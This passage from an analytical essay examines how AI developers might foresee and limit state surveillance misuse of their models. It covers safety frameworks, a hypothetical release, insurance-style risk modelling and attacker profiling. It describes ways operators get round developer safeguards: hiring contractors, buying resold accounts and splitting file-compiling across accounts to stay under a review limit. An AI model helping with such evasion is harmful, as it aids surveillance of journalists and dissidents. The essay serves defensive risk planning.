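The choice of experts may have contributed. The Oxford workshop included specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism, and one participant from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. None was listed as affiliated with an organisation of exiles or dissidents. Exiles or dissidents might have known how much of a security service's work is reading and filing.

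Goldstein and colleagues came closer to anticipating another problem that Anthropic later faced. They warned that keeping propagandists away from language models would be difficult because many governments hire marketing firms, which AI companies would probably give access for their legitimate work. The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform benefited from a similar ambiguity.

### Did the warnings change what companies built?

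In 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers consider assessing the risks of some work before publishing it. They also asked whether "central access", in which customers use a model on the developer's computers and never get a copy, could reduce misuse. OpenAI put the first idea into practice in 2019 with GPT-2 and the second in 2020 with GPT-3. Brundage and Jack Clark co-wrote both the 2018 report and OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release, so the warning very probably influenced the company.

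Central access has mattered a great deal because it lets a developer see what customers do and ban them. Without it, Anthropic could not have investigated the cases it published. Central access is also a convenient way to charge for a model, so OpenAI might well have chosen it for GPT-3 even if nobody had mentioned misuse.

Some other developers copied the cautious release of GPT-2. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in steps, and the company Hugging Face held back some of its models. But students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. By July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model as large as GPT-3. Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion gradually that year, but the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI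 Release* (2023).

Releasing a model in stages could delay misuse but not prevent it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because outside testers may otherwise fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. Even a well-run delay would do little to stop a rich government, which can build its own model.

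The 2023 study had a less visible effect. It assessed possible defences on technical feasibility, whether institutions could adopt them, the harm they might do and how much they would help. No defence did well on all four. The study also stressed cooperation between AI developers, social media companies and governments, and Anthropic now shares its findings with authorities and other companies. But security firms shared information about attackers long before 2023, so the study may not have prompted this.

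Actual misuse seems to have changed products more directly than forecasts did. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic, after studying the 832 accounts, updated the automated filters that look for dangerous users. It also introduced real-time blocks on activities such as ransomware development in its most capable models, and set up a verification programme for riskier requests that defenders may legitimately make. But Mishcon de Reya found in its own tests that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model interfered with the routine work of legitimate security professionals. The measures also came too late to protect the organisations that GTG-1002 had already broken into.

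## How could developers of frontier models use these methods?

Safeguards that a company adds after an attack come too late for the first victims. Many leading developers therefore have a safety framework, a published policy that says which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Writing one already takes some foresight, because the company has to decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, and in whose hands.

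### Current frameworks

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

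None of the twelve companies scored more than 10% on finding kinds of danger that nobody has yet identified. Most track two to four known dangers, typically weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Meta and xAI describe in some detail how an attack might unfold, but no company publishes probabilities for its scenarios. Nine also scored 10% or less on watching for new risks after release.

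These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. A developer with an excellent threat intelligence team would get little credit for the team if its framework didn't mention it. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, the researchers' organisation, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers from the same twelve companies' policies on hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Only Google DeepMind named states as attackers. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers, and others used labels such as "low-skilled actor" without explaining them. Magic, a smaller developer, gave unusually exact descriptions, including an attacker with the skills of a talented computer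 science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing.

Anthropic has changed how its scaling policy treats states several times. In March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That May it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by any state-compromised employee, where previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, bases its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on what "a well-resourced team" could do. The policy mentions users backed by "top-tier states" in connection with AI that automates research.

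Two laws now refer to safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

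A developer can also restrict who uses a model. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of concerns about cybersecurity. By November 2026, the company was offering one underlying model in two forms, according to its announcement of the 5.2 models. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. An application lets the company ask whom a customer works for. But the officials who compiled files on dissidents with Claude used ordinary models that required no application.

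### Do capability thresholds overlook clerical work?

Capability thresholds usually depend on whether a model lets people do something they otherwise couldn't, such as make a nerve agent without a chemist. Surveillance paperwork doesn't fit this test, because any clerk can already read a dissident's posts and summarise them. A model can make this work so cheap that a security service does far more of it, even though the service gains no new skill.

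Suppose a clerk earning $20 an hour needs ten hours to compile a file on one person, so each file costs $200. If a model drafts the file for $1 and the clerk spends 15 minutes checking it, the file costs $6. A budget of $1 million that once paid for 5,000 files now pays for about 167,000. A test of the model's abilities would show nothing alarming, because a junior employee could have written every file.

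Developers have a reason to keep such uses out of their frameworks. Anthropic says its framework focuses on catastrophic risks, while its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. A framework that tried to cover every misuse might well cover the worst ones less thoroughly. But banning a use does not by itself commit a company to look for it before release, or to publish a risk assessment, as Anthropic does for catastrophic risks.

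A threshold could instead depend on how people use a model. Anthropic's policy already does this in part, since its threshold for misaligned AI takes into account how heavily people rely on a system and how much access the system has. For surveillance, a developer might set a threshold for the number of private individuals on whom one customer compiles files. Choosing that number would be difficult because a newspaper's use of a model to sort through a leak can look much like a secret police force's use of it. But this kind of threshold would also cover mid-range models.

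### A procedure in six steps

A developer could use the better-supported foresight methods in sequence before each major release. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for the individual methods comes mostly from labour disputes, engineering plans and forecasting tournaments.

1. Collect similar past cases and record how each ended, including products that no state is known to have abused. Experts who forecast from analogies did better than experts who relied on unaided judgement.
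2. Ask engineers and outsiders to write pre-mortems separately. They should assume that the product sold well and that a security service then used it to harm people. In one experiment, pre-mortem teams found more high-quality risks than teams that brainstormed. It is only plausible that separate lists from different kinds of people are better than a joint one.
3. Role-play the service's response to each planned safeguard, with players who know that service. Role-players predicted decisions correctly about twice as often as people using unaided judgement, although one group of researchers produced most of this evidence. The benefit of players who know the service is only plausible.
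4. Turn the most worrying uses into dated questions, and have several people give probabilities independently before combining them. Tournaments provide good evidence for this, but mostly for events less than six months away.
5. Before anyone sees the forecasts, write down what the company will do for each range of results. This step is only plausible. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, but cite no trial of them. They also point out that a 20% chance of an event tells managers little about whether a particular action would change it, so forecasters need to estimate the probability under each option.
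6. Score the lists and the forecasts against what threat intelligence later finds. It is plausible, but untested for state misuse, that giving more weight to people with good records would improve later forecasts, as it did in tournaments.

### One release, worked through

A hypothetical company plans to release a mid-range model in March 2027. A new feature lets the model read thousands of documents and keep a file on every person they mention. The company expects newsrooms and law firms to buy it.

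The staff and two former investigators list twelve earlier products that sorted records about people. States seriously misused five of them (42%) within a year of release. People are more likely to remember products that were abused, so the forecasters treat 42% as probably too high.

Five engineers and five outsiders, among them exiled journalists and a former intelligence officer, then write pre-mortems. The engineers list 18 hostile uses and the outsiders 15, with six on both lists, for a total of 27 different uses. The overlap formula biologists use to estimate fish populations gives an estimated total of 18 × 15 / 6 = 45, so both groups may have missed 18 more. Nine uses appear only on the outsiders' list. In one, a security service hires a local software firm to compile the files, so no official opens an account.

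The company had planned only to refuse government customers. It runs ten simulations of how a security service would respond. The service hires a contractor in six, buys resold accounts in two, switches to an open model in one and gives up in one. Because refusing them stops the surveillance in only one of the ten simulations, the company designs a second safeguard. Customers must explain their purpose to a reviewer before an account can compile files on more than 100 private individuals.

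Forecasters who took no part in the role-play now estimate what will happen in the first twelve months.

| | Refuse governments only | Also set the 100-person limit |
|---|---|---|
| A state compiles files on more than 100 private individuals | 50% | 20% |
| Investigators detect this, if it happens | 60% | 75% |
| **A state does this and investigators detect it** | **30%** | **15%** |

Only the bottom row can be scored, because nobody will know about abuse that investigators miss. With the limit, the probability of actual abuse falls by 60%, but the probability of detected abuse falls by only half, because reviews also make abuse easier to detect.

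The managers had already agreed to adopt the limit if it cut the probability of abuse by at least 20 percentage points, and to sell the feature only to vetted customers if the probability still exceeded 25%. The forecast is a cut of 30 points, to 20%, so they adopt the limit and release the feature to everyone else.

The limit costs $400,000 a year, about $100,000 for reviews and the rest in lost sales. Since it lowers the probability of abuse by 0.3, it is worth the money if one such operation would do more than $400,000 / 0.3, or about $1.3 million, of harm. The managers cannot get a dollar value for a journalist's imprisonment from a forecast, but they can consider whether the harm would exceed that figure.

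A year later, investigators have found four hostile operations. Reviewers stopped three at the limit. In the fourth, a state's contractor compiled files on 340 journalists by spreading the work over several accounts, each with fewer than 100 files. The 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.72. The combined list included all three operations that reviewers stopped. It also included the use of a contractor, but not splitting the files across accounts, so recall is 75% or 100% depending on how strictly the judge reads the list. A second role-play, after the company had designed the limit, might have revealed this tactic.

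One bad score is weak evidence of how good the forecasters are. Suppose the company asked 40 questions about all its products that year, ten of the events happened, and the average Brier score was 0.14. Somebody who answered 25% every time would have got a worse score, 0.19, so the forecasters distinguished likely events from unlikely ones.

### Dark speculation

The forecasters in this example stayed out of the role-play so that a memorable performance would not sway them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar separation for estimating the risk of AI catastrophes, in which one group writes the scenarios and insurance underwriters assign the probabilities and losses.

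They take the idea from an American government programme for terrorism insurance. In one of its exercises, insurers had to imagine a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and spreading radioactive caesium-137 about ten kilometres downwind. The insurers then estimated their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened.

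Carpenter and colleagues propose turning such exercises into a regular cycle. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or part of a government, writes a detailed story of a previously unimagined catastrophe. The underwriters estimate how likely it is in a given period and how much damage it would do, and update their estimates of harms that have already occurred. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts again with a new one.

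The total loss follows a standard insurance model:

X(t) = Σ Zᵢ, summed from i = 1 to N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th one. In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at random at a constant average rate λ, and the size of each loss does not depend on the others or on how many there are. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected total is λ × t × ξ.

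Suppose a catastrophe happens on average once every five years and costs $50 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. But the chance of no catastrophe in five years is e⁻¹, or 37%, so a company could go that long without one and wrongly conclude that it was safe. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $50 million, the standard deviation of the five-year total is about $71 million, which is more than the expected loss.

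The model also gives a formula for how much an analyst underestimates the risk by not speculating. Suppose past kinds of harm cost $10 million a year, and underwriters estimate that a new kind would occur once in ten years and cost $200 million each time, adding $20 million a year. An analyst who does not speculate systematically might still allow for a fraction π of this extra risk and would then underestimate the total by (1 − π)λξ, where λξ is the extra $20 million a year. If π is a quarter, the analyst estimates $15 million a year instead of $30 million.

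This result depends heavily on the assumption that the underwriters are right on average. If vivid stories impress underwriters as much as they impressed Tetlock's experts, speculation could make the estimate worse. This danger is one of Carpenter and colleagues' main reasons for keeping writers and underwriters apart. Writers can make a story as frightening as they like if the underwriters are free to give it a probability near zero. In the model, separation helps as long as the underwriters correct exaggerated stories strongly enough. The paper contains proofs but no experiment, so we don't know whether real underwriters would do this.

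The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent because insurers were asked to estimate losses, not probabilities. Underwriters also learn much of what they know from insurance claims, and there is no claim when a security service arrests an exile's brother. Developers would also need scenarios that don't overlap. If one covers a contractor who compiles files and another covers a state that hunts exiles, the same operation could fit both, and adding the two losses would count it twice.

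A constant rate is unrealistic for hacking because attackers copy what works, as they did after the espionage campaign through Claude Code. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in clusters and argue that others could extend the model to allow for this.

A developer could adopt the separation without the insurance mathematics by having one team write the scenarios, another forecast, and a manager from neither team decide what to do. The model suggests that the early rounds are worth the most, because people outside the process gradually learn to imagine similar dangers themselves. A company unsure of the method's value could therefore try a few rounds, score the forecasts and decide whether to continue.

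### Profiling attackers and planning responses

Many developers test how dangerous a model is without first specifying who might use it. Zhang proposes that they describe each possible attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

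One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who has laboratory training and several months to spare but little money. This person already knows the biology, so testing whether a model can teach biology to novices would not be very useful. A better test would give people with similar training a planning task and measure how much the model helps them.

Zhang designed the scheme for hacking and weapons of mass destruction, but it might also help with surveillance. The consultant who built Mali's platform apparently worked alone, which would be the lowest level for organisation, but would probably be at the highest level for infrastructure, since the platform covered all three national mobile networks. A company looking for a "well-resourced state actor" might have expected a large department and overlooked a lone engineer.

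The scheme is less useful for telling one government from another. The top levels have no upper limit, so a small country's agency with $11 million gets the same rating for money as a superpower with billions. None of the six attributes covers legal power, such as the power a security service may have to order a telephone company to hand over its records.

A profile can also show when a test allows too little computing. Zhang cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at hacking tasks more often when testers let them use more computing. A test that tightly limits computing could make a model look much safer than it would be in the hands of a government.

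Zhang considers profiling most urgent for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their developers have to make every important decision before release. These developers would also depend on other organisations to discover misuse and score their forecasts. Yet major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they anticipate.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), writing for governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, start planning from the response instead of the attacker. They think AI is too unpredictable for a plan to rest on the most likely future. Influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not allow for a virus like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

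Their method begins with scenarios chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, whether or not they are likely. Three yes-or-no features, which might include whether anyone intends the harm, give eight combinations. The researchers look for a scenario to fit each combination in four areas: biology, hacking, loss of control and concentration of power. Raters then judge each action a government might need to take, such as shutting down a model, against every scenario. They ask whether the action applies, whether the government could take it in time and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects.

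Planners can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might choose the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, while another might prepare only for the worst. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and Mengesha and colleagues do not rely much on the ranking.

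A developer could rate its own abilities in the same way. In the worked example, tracing accounts belonging to the same operator would help against contractors who split their files, and probably against buyers of resold accounts. Refusing government customers would help only if the service applied under its own name. The company could therefore justify better tracing without deciding which story was more likely.

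The choice of scenarios still matters. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios that American emergency planners once used involved terrorism, which skewed their list of capabilities towards it. Capability-based planning also can't show whether a particular safeguard is worth $400,000 a year, because that depends on how likely the abuse is. It seems better suited to choosing general abilities, such as tracing accounts or warning victims, while forecasts seem better suited to decisions about a single product.

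### Would published scenarios help attackers?

Carpenter and colleagues want agencies to publish their scenarios, but they recognise that malicious people could learn from them. The harm would depend on how detailed the scenarios are. A security service already knows that a chatbot can summarise news articles, but it might learn a lot from reading that the company's limit applies to each account separately.

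A company could publish its probabilities and scores but give the full scenarios only to an outside reviewer. Anthropic already removes sensitive details from its public risk reports, and its policy provides for outside experts to review them. A company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each forecast, a short code computed from the text. When it later released the forecast, anyone could check that the text was unchanged. The reviewer would still need to know how many forecasts the company had registered, because the company could otherwise register contradictory forecasts and reveal only the most accurate.

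### Are the false alarms worth paying for?

Suppose 20,000 customers use the invented company's file-keeping feature, and 200 of them reach the limit for legitimate reasons. The three hostile operations that the reviewers stopped also reach it, so fewer than 2% of the 203 reviews find anything wrong. Each review takes five hours at $100 an hour, so together they cost $101,500, or roughly $34,000 for each hostile operation found.

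That many false alarms may be acceptable if they only lead to a review, but it is far too many for automatic bans, which would block 200 innocent customers to stop three hostile ones. Some of the innocent customers might be journalists investigating the same governments. A company should therefore ask questions on weak evidence and close accounts only on strong evidence. It should also count the customers who leave because of the questions.

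### What if the company ignores the results?

Companies can abandon decisions they fixed in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments.

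Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The argument about competitors may be sound, but a company can use it to escape almost any burdensome commitment. The argument is weaker for a modest safeguard, such as a limit on files, because it would not put a developer far behind its rivals.

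None of the six steps can force managers to act, but a reviewer with a copy of the decision rules can make inaction harder to hide by asking why the company did not follow them. Few developers have described anyone inside the company who could do this. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven frameworks scored 0% on internal audits. California's fines may help where a company has put its rules in its framework, though a large developer could easily afford $1 million. The fines could also lead companies to write vaguer rules.

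### Won't banned users move to open models?

Some developers have already used these methods. How much a ban achieves depends on how many users switch to another model and how well that model works for them. Suppose a developer bans ten surveillance operations. Three give up, and seven switch to an open model with which they get 60% as much done. The surveillance that remains is equivalent to 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 of the original operations, so the bans have reduced surveillance by 58%. If the open model were 95% as good, the reduction would be only about a third.

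Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. For difficult hacking, that delay may give defenders useful time to repair their systems. But open models are probably already good enough to summarise articles and fill in forms, so banning a clerk who uses a closed model for this work may do little more than inconvenience them.

The developer may still learn things before the ban that nobody else could. Its records may show whom a security service was watching, and it could warn those people or pass their names to an organisation that can reach them safely. But the service can keep using the model against its targets while the developer observes, so a company should decide in advance how long to observe an operation before closing it.
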